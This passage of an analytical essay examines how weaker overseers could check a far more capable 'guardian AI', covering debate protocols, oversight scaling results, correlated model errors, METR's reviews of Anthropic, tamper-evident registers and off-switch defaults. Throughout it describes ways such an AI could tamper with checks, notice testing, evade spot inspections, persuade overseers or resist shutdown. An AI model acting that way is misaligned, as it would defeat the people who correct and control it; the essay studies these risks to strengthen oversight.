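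Rost's claim is much stronger where overseers can't check results independently, as would be the case for many of a guardian AI's most important decisions. Suppose the AI bans a line of biological research because it predicts that the research would cause a deadly epidemic, and no epidemic follows. The ban itself prevents anyone from finding out whether the AI saved millions of lives or banned something harmless.

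A long record without a catastrophe would be only limited evidence that a guardian works. If the chance of catastrophe without a guardian were 1% each year, a useless guardian would still have a 61% chance of getting through its first fifty years without one (0.99⁵⁰), and a 13% chance of getting through the AI Nanny's full 200 years.

In such cases transparency, answerability and sanction fail together, much as Rost says. The overseers can't follow the AI's reasoning, can't tell whether its explanation is true, and don't know whether it deserves a penalty. They would have the same difficulty with a human adviser whose predictions they couldn't check, but in that case they could at least ask another expert of similar ability.

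Sanctions can also fail when the test results are clear. The villagers' water tests might prove that the AI had ignored the poisoned wells for years, but that would be no use if the AI could stop its overseers from switching it off. The capability gap matters here because it lets the AI resist, and better testing would not help with that. An AI that was brilliant at chemistry but had no control over robots or its own power supply would pose much less of a problem, but Goertzel's proposal gives the AI Nanny control over robots too.

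A capable AI might also tamper with the checks. If the overseers judged it by the number of poisoned wells, it could influence which wells they tested. Rost worries that the AI might be the only one able to tell whether a measure still tracked what people cared about. The villagers could guard against this by choosing wells at random and using a laboratory that the AI did not control, but there is no comparable test for a more abstract goal, such as keeping humanity safe.

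Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by its results. For a threat list, that would mean letting the AI decide on wood preservatives and paint strippers but not on research that might one day cause a catastrophe. This limit would avoid much of the problem but exclude most of the dangers that Goertzel wanted the AI Nanny to prevent. How many of those dangers people could let it handle depends partly on how well weaker judges can check pieces of a stronger system's work.

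## Can less capable overseers check a more capable system?

In mathematics, a very weak checker can safely rely on a very strong prover. In 2026, AI systems proved many theorems that no person had managed to prove. They wrote some of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow fixed rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks each step. The kernel could never have found the proofs, but it only has to detect a step that breaks the rules.

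The 2026 timeline of Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, includes new results about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. The Lean versions passed the checks of a tool called Comparator. People write down the statement they want proved, and Comparator confirms that the submitted file proves exactly that statement and uses no unapproved assumptions.

People must still check some things themselves. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises newcomers to set up their files so others can compile the proof independently, and to make sure Lean is really checking it. Someone must also confirm that the theorem means what its author thinks. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula that looks right on paper may mean something else. But a one-page statement is much easier to read than a proof of several thousand pages.

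### Why a threat is harder to check than a theorem

Suppose a guardian AI reports that the wood preservative is a threat. Logic alone can't settle this, because the report combines several claims about the world with a judgment about what matters:

| Claim | How the overseers could check it |
|---|---|
| The preservative has reached the wells | Test wells chosen at random |
| That dose makes people ill | Compare the villagers' health with that of people elsewhere, which is slow and uncertain |
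| Builders could manage without it | Ask builders, who may have reasons to exaggerate |
| The harm outweighs the benefit | No test exists, so they must decide for themselves |

Wrongful omissions from a threat list are even harder to catch than wrongful listings, because it is harder to check that a danger is absent than that it is present. If the AI reports a security flaw in a power station's software, it can demonstrate the flaw by crashing a copy of the software. If it reports that there is no flaw, the overseers would need a mathematical proof, which would cover only the kinds of failure that somebody had thought to define.

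### Debate between AI systems

Overseers who can't check a claim themselves could have a second AI attack it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the rules in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018):

1. The overseers ask a question, and two AIs defend different answers.
2. The AIs take turns making short statements, in which they can attack each other's claims.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
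4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

Each AI is rewarded only for winning the debate, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

A board game shows why a second adviser can help so much. Suppose the overseers want to know whether White can force a win within 40 moves, 20 by each side, and Black has 30 options on every turn. A single adviser who wrote out White's winning strategy would have to cover 30²⁰ sequences of replies, or about 3 × 10²⁹. Two advisers could play the game instead, and if both played perfectly, the overseers would learn the answer by watching 40 moves.

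In the general result, the judge's working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With a written argument from one adviser, the judge can decide the class of questions called NP, whose answers have short proofs. With two opposed advisers who play perfectly, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists almost universally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

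A single adviser can match this if the judge may ask it random questions, as Adi Shamir proved around 1990. But Shamir's method requires translating the whole question into algebra, which nobody can do for a question like "Could builders manage without this preservative?" A debate can include steps that rest on human judgment because the protocol "relativises". *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) closely links this property to whether oversight can keep up with more capable systems.

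The theorem assumes that the judge gets the final step right, though, and that the honest adviser can always find the flaw in a false argument.

### Arguments too long to check

A judge can handle an argument with 1,024 steps if an opponent narrows down where the error is. The opponent says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds the judge has a single step to check.

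Debate fails if the opponent knows that the argument is wrong but not where. For example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. A dishonest debater who claimed that the number was prime could split the claim into 1,000 parts, each covering a different range of possible factors. An honest opponent would know that at least one part was false but could only guess which. The judge couldn't believe an opponent who said only that there was an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say that about a correct argument.

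Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without anyone planning it in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes giving the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
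4. They repeat the process on that claim until the judge can check what is left.

Bob no longer has to find the error. He could estimate a 99.9% chance that each of the 1,000 ranges contains no factor. If Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, she can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. But if the ranges were independent, the chance that none contained a factor would be only 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so the judge would have no good reason to accept Alice's claim.

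A correct argument that depended on 1,000 uncertain steps would fail in the same way. The method therefore needs stable arguments, whose conclusions would not change if the probabilities were slightly different. Evidence from 100 separate wells is stable because the conclusion would hold even if a few of the tests were wrong. If an argument is unstable, Alice may be unable to establish a true claim even when she is honest, though an honest Bob can still defeat a false one.

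If an AI loses a debate whenever its claim rests on one long chain of uncertain inferences, debate is a safe way to check a threat list only when rejecting a true claim does little harm. A correct warning about an epidemic might rest on such a chain and would then be rejected.

### Debate in experiments

Julian Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about short stories that the judge had not read. Judges answered correctly 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%.

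In these experiments the debaters knew more than the judge mainly because they had read the story. They could quote it, and in Khan's experiments a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried questions on which the AI debaters had no extra text and were simply more capable than the AI judge, which is closer to the case of a guardian AI. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer these questions alone.

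The kind of judge matters too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) state their finding in their title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. This is encouraging for human overseers but a problem for anyone who hopes to save them work by using weaker AIs as judges.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already believe. This helps the judge if those beliefs are true, but otherwise it makes the models' mistakes more convincing. The study can't show which effect is larger, because the judge was an AI with almost as much knowledge as the debaters, and the study's design made it impossible to measure the judge's accuracy.

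### How oversight changes with the gap

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how often a weaker AI succeeds in overseeing a stronger one. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player who is D points behind has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

so a player 400 points behind scores about 9%. Each model had one rating for general ability and others for its skill at overseeing, or at resisting oversight, in particular games. In their framework, a model's skill at a game rises in a straight line with general ability between two plateaus. Below the lower one, the model is too weak to play properly, and above the upper one, extra ability makes no difference.

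The upper plateau is good news for the weaker party, where it exists. An adult who knows noughts and crosses can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Engels and his co-authors tested their framework on a modified version of Nim, a simple game of removing objects from piles, and then applied it to four games that are more like real oversight. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the overseers did as follows:

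| Game | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The true answer wins | 51.7% |
| Mafia | The group identifies a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | The overseer finds a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The overseer wins a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time on any question with two possible answers. It may mean only that the stronger side could not mislead the judge more often than chance would. Success rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger.

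These figures are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Whether extra levels help depends on how steeply the success rate falls as the capability gap widens. Suppose an overseer succeeds 60% of the time across a gap of 400 Elo points and 90% across 200. Two steps of 200 then succeed 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which is better than 60% for one step of 400. But if oversight followed chess scores, the extra step would make things worse. A chess player 200 points behind has an expected score of 24%, so two steps would succeed 6% of the time, compared with 9% for one.

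The percentages apply to particular games and language models and are not a prediction of how people would fare against a guardian AI. However, they suggest that the kind of task matters a great deal even when the capability gap stays the same.

### When every adviser makes the same mistake

A second AI can expose the first one's errors only if it doesn't share them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, so the best available models may be the least able to correct one another.

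*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even larger overlap. When models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 gave the right answer.

Voting discarded the right answer when only one model had it and the majority shared a misconception. A debate might do better if that model could quote the relevant statute and the judge could look it up. As with Milgrom and Roberts's human advocates, someone has to be able to prove the right answer.

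Some of the agreement between models comes from bad test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. In a few cases, nearly every model chose the same "wrong" answer because the question was flawed. An overseer who finds every AI disagreeing with the official answer should therefore recheck that answer too.

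### What METR found at Anthropic

People already have to judge AI systems that they don't fully understand, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has published several reviews of how AI companies do this. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from misalignment, or AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The company argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, the company rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

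Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

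The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters more here than their agreement. If overseers feel safe mainly because a system can't yet do much harm, they will lose that reassurance as it improves, and a guardian AI would by design be capable enough to do great harm.

METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was over how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, since a model may notice that it is being tested. In August, Anthropic listed as one limitation of its argument that models might notice testing more often than it believed.

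METR's October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. However, it had left some examples out of the public version of the report, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had more access for its next two assessments, both published on 5 November, which covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was more critical of the February edition of the risk report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that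 the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

The second November document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and say when they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

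Readers can use that disclosure to see how much they are taking on trust, but not to check METR's reasoning. Redactions mattered less earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

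Outsiders have done particularly well at finding specific faults. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is easy to confirm once someone has demonstrated it. However, these were people testing tools built by other people, so the results provide little evidence of how they would fare against a far more capable AI.

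### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October, evaluators have begun working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) give the terms for METR's six staff at Anthropic. OpenAI described its arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
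|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can | What the agreed scope of each project covers |
| Who decides whether to publish | METR; the company has no veto | The evaluators |
| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

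METR's terms at Anthropic are better in one important respect, because an evaluator with an employee's access can follow up unexpected problems that one with a fixed scope might miss. OpenAI's use of four organisations has a different advantage, since evaluators with different methods are less likely to overlook the same thing. Anthropic also works with other evaluators but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

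Money is a further complication. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but a firm that hopes to keep a contract still has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

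*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other scientists could then tell which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. The redactions in November show that even a determined evaluator can fall far short of this transparency.

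None of these agreements appears to let an evaluator stop a company from training or releasing a model. Rost expects transparency, answerability and sanction to fail together under a superintelligent authority, but outsiders at these companies have gained considerable transparency and little power to sanction.

### What favours the weaker party

Overseers are in the best position when they can test a result themselves, as the Lean kernel does. Where they can't, they need an opponent that is roughly as capable as the system, gains by exposing its errors and has different blind spots. Two equally capable AIs from one developer might still fail to correct each other. Overseers also need an argument that still holds despite a few mistakes.

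Checking also works better when the overseers choose what to examine and the system makes many similar decisions. Suppose a guardian AI decides on 1,000 chemicals, and the overseers fully reinvestigate 60 of them at random. If 5% of its decisions are wrong, the overseers have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only one decision is wrong, their chance of finding it is 6%. They would probably notice an AI that was habitually lenient towards timber firms, but would probably miss one that had left a single catastrophic weapon off the list.

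## Which safeguards would still work against a far more capable enforcer?

Spot checks can miss a single catastrophic omission, so the most valuable safeguards work even when nobody notices the mistake. Three questions help identify them: whether overseers must judge the substance of a decision, such as whether a preservative is poisonous; whether their information comes only from the enforcer; and who carries out the remedy if the enforcer resists.

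| Safeguard | Must overseers judge the substance? | Does the information come from the enforcer alone? | Who carries out the remedy if the enforcer resists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Not for a lapse, but they must for a renewal | Not for a lapse, which needs only a clock | A lock or power supply outside the enforcer's control |
| Scientific advice | Yes | Often, unless the advisers have their own instruments | Nobody, because advice has no force |
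| Public register | Not to see whether an entry exists, but they must to assess its grounds | Not if other people keep copies | Equipment that refuses unregistered permits |
| Challenge right | Yes, whoever hears the case must | Not if challengers can gather their own evidence | A court, if anyone can enforce its orders |
| Appointment rules | Yes, the appointees must | Often | The appointees, if anyone obeys them |

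If outsiders are trying to distort the list and the AI faithfully follows its rules, the AI can carry out the remedy itself, often better than people could, because it has no personal ties to the outsiders and doesn't forget dates. But if the AI is distorting the list, good answers to the first two questions help little unless something other than the AI can act.

### A lapse that doesn't need the AI's help

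If the furniture factory's exemption ends on 30 June 2028, the overseers can tell that it has ended without understanding solvents or asking the AI. This makes expiry the most dependable of the five safeguards against outsiders.

Suppose, though, that the AI wants the factory to keep running, perhaps because the factory also makes parts for the AI's robots. The exemption lapses on paper, but the AI doesn't remove the drums of stripper. The lapse matters only if it takes effect without the AI having to act. For example, the factory could draw its stripper from a tank with an electronic lock that stays shut unless the overseers issue a new code every month.

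Overseers could limit the AI's own powers in the same way, by building robots that stop unless they receive a new signed permission each week. People could then withdraw the AI's authority by not signing, and the AI would have to act conspicuously to keep it. But this works only if the AI can't forge the permissions, remove the locks that require them, or build robots without those locks. Goertzel's AI Nanny would fail this condition because it would have links to robot factories.

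### Which way should the default point?

A lapsed exemption restores protection, while a lapsed threat entry removes it. Suppose that releasing a real danger costs 1,000 and restricting something harmless costs 10. If p is the chance that a substance is dangerous, lifting the restriction has an expected cost of 1,000p, and keeping it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). Keeping it is better whenever

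p > 10/1,010 ≈ 1%

This supports the Stockholm Convention's opposite defaults, under which listings stay and exemptions lapse when nobody decides.

With a guardian AI there are two exceptions:

| What nobody has renewed | If it lapses | If it stays | Safer default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat entry that people adopted | A danger becomes legal | A harmless product may remain banned | Stay, with mandatory review |
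| A factory's exemption | The ban applies again | A favour may continue | Lapse |
| A threat entry that the AI added itself | A danger may become legal | The AI keeps a power that nobody gave it | Lapse, after enough time for people to decide |
| An exemption for the AI's off switch | The AI may suppress the switch | People can still stop the AI | Stay |

People might exempt the off switch from the AI Nanny's rule against technologies that threaten its work. If the exemption then expired because a legislature was too busy to renew it, they could lose the means to correct every later mistake. The harm from restricting the switch would be far greater than 10. If it were also 1,000, the break-even point would rise from 1% to 50%, and the harm from permanently losing control could easily exceed 1,000.

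Entries that the AI adds itself are harder to handle. Its warning about a new virus may be correct, but one stubborn overseer could stall the vote to confirm it. When the AI's provisional entry lapsed, ordinary human inspectors could take over enforcing the ban. The virus would remain illegal, but the AI would lose its authority to act against it. People would get weaker protection than the AI could offer, but a stalled vote would not give the AI a permanent new power.

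### When the enforcer advises on renewal

Overseers who can tell that an exemption has ended may still have to ask the AI whether to renew it. If they follow its advice 95% of the time, a five-year exemption that the AI favours will last 100 years on average (5/0.05), so the expiry date will have made little difference.

The overseers could refuse to renew any exemption unless somebody other than the AI can test the case for it. A furniture factory, for example, could meet this condition by letting a laboratory try a citrus stripper on oak veneer. Some deserving applicants would fail because only the AI understood why they needed the exemption. That is tolerable for a furniture factory but much more serious for a hospital, so the overseers should pay for independent tests where lives depend on the result.

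### Registers that nobody can secretly edit

An ordinary register is only as reliable as whoever keeps it. If the AI maintained the database of exemptions, it could delete an entry or change a date. Web security has a partial solution that works even if the overseers are less clever than the record keeper.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a digital document in which a company called a certification authority vouches for its identity. A false certificate can help a criminal impersonate the bank. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for suspicious certificates.

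The logs use hash functions, which turn a record of any length into a short string. Changing one letter of the record produces a completely different string. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out the method, which would work like this for a register of eight exemptions:

1. The operator hashes each exemption, giving eight strings.
2. It joins the strings in pairs and hashes each pair, giving four strings. It repeats this until one is left, called the root.
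3. It signs the root and publishes it.
4. To prove that the factory's exemption is in the log, it supplies three other strings from the calculation. Anyone can combine them with the exemption and check that the result matches the root.
5. When the log grows, it supplies a similar proof that the new version contains everything in the old one.

The proof stays short because each step doubles the number of records it can cover. About 20 strings are enough to prove that an entry is in a log of a million. If the operator later altered the factory's end date, the new root would be inconsistent with the old one. A villager who had kept the old root could detect the change with a simple program, without needing to know about paint stripper.

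This protection works only if nobody can find two different records with the same hash. Researchers found such a pair for an older hash function, SHA-1, in 2017, and a far more capable AI might find one for newer functions. The operator could also show different versions of the log to different people. Laurie and his co-authors warn that users must still trust each log to some extent, because the standard doesn't solve that problem. People can reduce the risk by comparing the roots they receive and using several operators.

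In an early case, outsiders used the searchable logs to find problems that a company's own audit had missed. In 2015 Symantec, then a major certification authority, admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the organisations whose web addresses they covered. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more questionable certificates using only the logs and a few minutes of work. Symantec then audited itself again and found 164 more, plus 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered.

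Logging was still incomplete at the time, so Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. The rule later covered all publicly trusted authorities. *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, a US government notice, explains that from July 2018 Google's Chrome browser rejected their newly issued certificates unless they were in a log. An authority could still issue an unlogged certificate, but it would not work for visitors using Chrome.

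### A perfect log with missing exemptions

A log proves what somebody recorded, but it can't show that somebody granted an exemption without recording it. If a minister secretly exempts the furniture factory, the register can be mathematically perfect and still omit it.

A guardian AI that honoured only logged exemptions would close this gap against outsiders. This strengthens the rule that exemptions must be registered, because the AI could check the register at every site, every day.

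It would do little against an AI that made exceptions of its own. On the web, one company issues the certificate and another company's browser decides whether to accept it. A guardian AI would be in the browser's position. If it skipped inspecting the drums at a favoured factory, it would leave no false document to find. Overseers could plant drums at 100 random sites to see whether the AI seized them. If it spared one site in 50, they would have about an 87% chance of catching it (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), but an AI with worldwide surveillance might notice them planting the drums.

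Separate equipment would help more. The lock on the factory's tank could check the log itself and open only for a registered exemption. Its software could be small enough for people to inspect, like the kernel that checks Lean proofs. This works where a dangerous activity depends on something people can lock, such as a chemical tank or a machine that makes DNA, but not where the materials are available everywhere.

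Someone also has to check the registers. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued 12 unauthorized certificates for an address belonging to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The certificates appeared in public logs from February 2024, but Cloudflare didn't act until September 2025. Cloudflare ran a service that alerted customers to unauthorized certificates, but its own alerts didn't cover this kind of address. It also issued too many certificates for its staff to review by hand.

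Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. But most programs that use this address to look up websites don't require logging, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". A guardian AI might produce millions of log entries a day, so the overseers would need other AIs to read them.

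An enforcer that can't read the register should also assume that there are no exemptions. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires proof of logging from at least two separate operators, but the browser stops enforcing the rule if its list of approved logs is more than 70 days old. That is reasonable for a laptop that has missed updates, because it could otherwise not reach websites that used newer logs. It would be a mistake for exemptions to a ban on nerve agents, because anyone who could block updates for ten weeks could switch off the check. The off switch should again be an exception to this default, and its protection should be part of the AI's basic design so that it doesn't depend on a download.

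### Giving the overseers their own AI

Scientific advisers, board members and people who hear challenges all have to judge the substance. An independent AI could help each of them in different ways.

Advisers would gain someone able to follow the guardian's chemistry, but not necessarily any new facts. Someone cleverer reading the published papers on Novichok might have done no better than the OPCW's advisers. The advisers would also need their own laboratories and the right to collect samples.

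Challengers would gain most from lower costs. A villager with $500 at stake won't spend $20,000 to contest the missing wood preservative, but might well contest it if an AI could prepare the case for $100. The timber firm could use AI too, though, and file a thousand objections in a morning. Whoever hears the cases would then need an AI to sort them, and anyone who could influence that AI could decide which challenges people saw.

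Diverse appointments would offer the least protection if all the appointees used the same AI. Fifteen members with 15 separate patrons are unlikely to be captured together, but if they all rely on one AI's briefings, they in effect share a single patron. Giving them different AIs helps only to the extent that the AIs make different mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and the correlation between their errors is ρ (rho), the chance that both accept a given false claim is

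p² + ρp(1 − p)

Some invented error rates, with correlations close to those in the study, show what matters most:

| Each AI's error rate | Correlation | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Halving the error rate helps more here than replacing one AI with a less similar one. The experiments on 15 models gave a similar result. One set of tests read the models' judgments from their internal activity. In those tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so overseers should test the particular pair they plan to use.

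Models from different developers may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between them.

The study also found that AI judges underrate models that are more accurate than they are. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer as a mistake. A less capable AI reviewing a guardian's threat list might therefore reject true warnings it didn't understand.

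Shared errors could also undermine appeals. In the study's hiring simulation, each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its AI ranked highest. With 20 employers, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the employers had chosen independently. The second hospital might likewise lose its application for the sterilising gas and then lose every appeal for the same bad reason.

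Forecasts are a particular worry, because a guardian's most important listings would depend on them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. When forecasters have equally large errors, averaging n of them is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

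independent ones. By this formula the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1. GPT-4o is now old, and later models might be less alike, although the earlier finding that more accurate models share more errors gives little reason to expect it.

A second AI reviewer still helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the defects detected by two runs of the same model overlapped by 52%, compared with 37–46% for different models. A reviewer that finds even one extra fault may be well worth using, provided that the overseers don't treat its agreement as proof.

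Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test for overseers who can't judge for themselves whether a statement is true. The overseers can ask each AI separately whether the statement is true and whether its opposite is true. If two AIs accept both, they share an error, which the overseers can detect without knowing the right answer. The test would catch careless reviewers, but it would miss AIs that consistently accepted the same falsehood and rejected the truth.

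All these arrangements could fail together if the guardian supplied the evidence. Even ten reviewers with very different designs would agree that the wells are clean if they all relied on the same false measurements. A guardian might also persuade the overseers directly, or find an argument that worked on most AI reviewers. The reviewers should have separate instruments and record their conclusions in a tamper-evident log before hearing the guardian's case. The overseers could then see which reviewers changed their minds afterwards. Some would have good reasons, but a sudden switch by all of them would be a warning sign.

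### Many guardians instead of one

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose avoiding a single guardian by having different parties deploy many AIs at once, for different ends, so that none can dominate. They compare this to the US Constitution, whose framers cared more about preventing tyranny than about producing the best possible government. The drawbacks include slow decisions and occasional gridlock.

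Their plan for dangerous nanotechnology comes closer to enforcing a threat list. A network of automated monitors would watch for weapons but reveal nothing to people unless it detected something that met criteria agreed in advance. The monitors would also watch one another and take immediate physical action against any that malfunctioned. The designs would be open to inspection, and all parties would deploy the network at the same time.

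Decentralising the enforcer would make it harder to bribe or reprogram one watcher. But the agreed criteria are a threat list too. If the timber firm kept its preservative out of them, thousands of honest monitors would ignore the poisoned wells. Control of the list stays centralised unless different groups can also write it. But if every group had to agree to a new entry, any one of them could block it.

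Peterson and colleagues put much of their hope in software with mathematical proofs of security. They argue that a sound proof holds however intelligent the attacker is. Their main example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has such a proof and survived a deliberate attack by experts. This is the best available answer to the capability gap, but the guarantee depends on the proof's assumptions, which could be false if, for instance, someone has built a hidden weakness into the chip. The safer hardware that Peterson and colleagues describe would run at least ten times slower, and they doubt that anyone would adopt it.

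They also acknowledge that the first country to finish its monitoring network might attack before its rivals could deploy theirs, and they see "no simple answer" to this. They are less worried that an AI might talk its handlers into releasing it, because they find it implausible that the handlers would be so gullible. That judgment seems too confident, since people couldn't measure such a system's persuasive ability in advance.

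Cotra raises a different objection on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Developers are likely to train rival AIs in broadly similar ways. If the training went wrong, the American and Chinese military AIs might cooperate against both governments, even if they wanted different things. Using several AIs as watchers would then offer little more protection than using one.

One company might also pull far ahead. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous capability gap. If that company were Anthropic, people might have to rely on Claude itself for protection from Claude. Governments could try to keep several companies level, but a closer race leaves each of them less time for safety. Cotra would rather require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outsider would have to verify that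 companies met both requirements.

### Guarding against the people in charge

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses on people who might use AI to seize power. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems openly loyal to one leader could replace them. AI systems could also have secret loyalties, which one generation could build into the next, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

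Many of their recommendations are familiar safeguards in a new setting:

- Developers should publish rules that forbid their AI from helping with a coup, and have several independent groups test whether it follows them.
- Auditors should look for secret loyalties, and security measures should restrain senior executives as well as outsiders.
- Developers should disclose what their systems can do and give several independent parties access to them.
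- Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no one person should control enough of it to stage a coup.

These measures would help most against capture by insiders. Suppose a minister ordered the guardian to list a rival party's communications equipment as a threat. An AI that followed published rules could refuse, and a second supplier's system might expose the order. Davidson and his co-authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but think some, such as technically enforced terms of service, would be hard for one person to remove.

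Some developers also keep versions of their models that obey almost any request, which gives whoever can use them a very broad exemption. A reader of the report's summary on LessWrong, an online forum, asked why anyone should train such a model. The reply was that developers could make one only when a test required it and delete it afterwards. That would make the exemption temporary, although someone would have to confirm the deletion.

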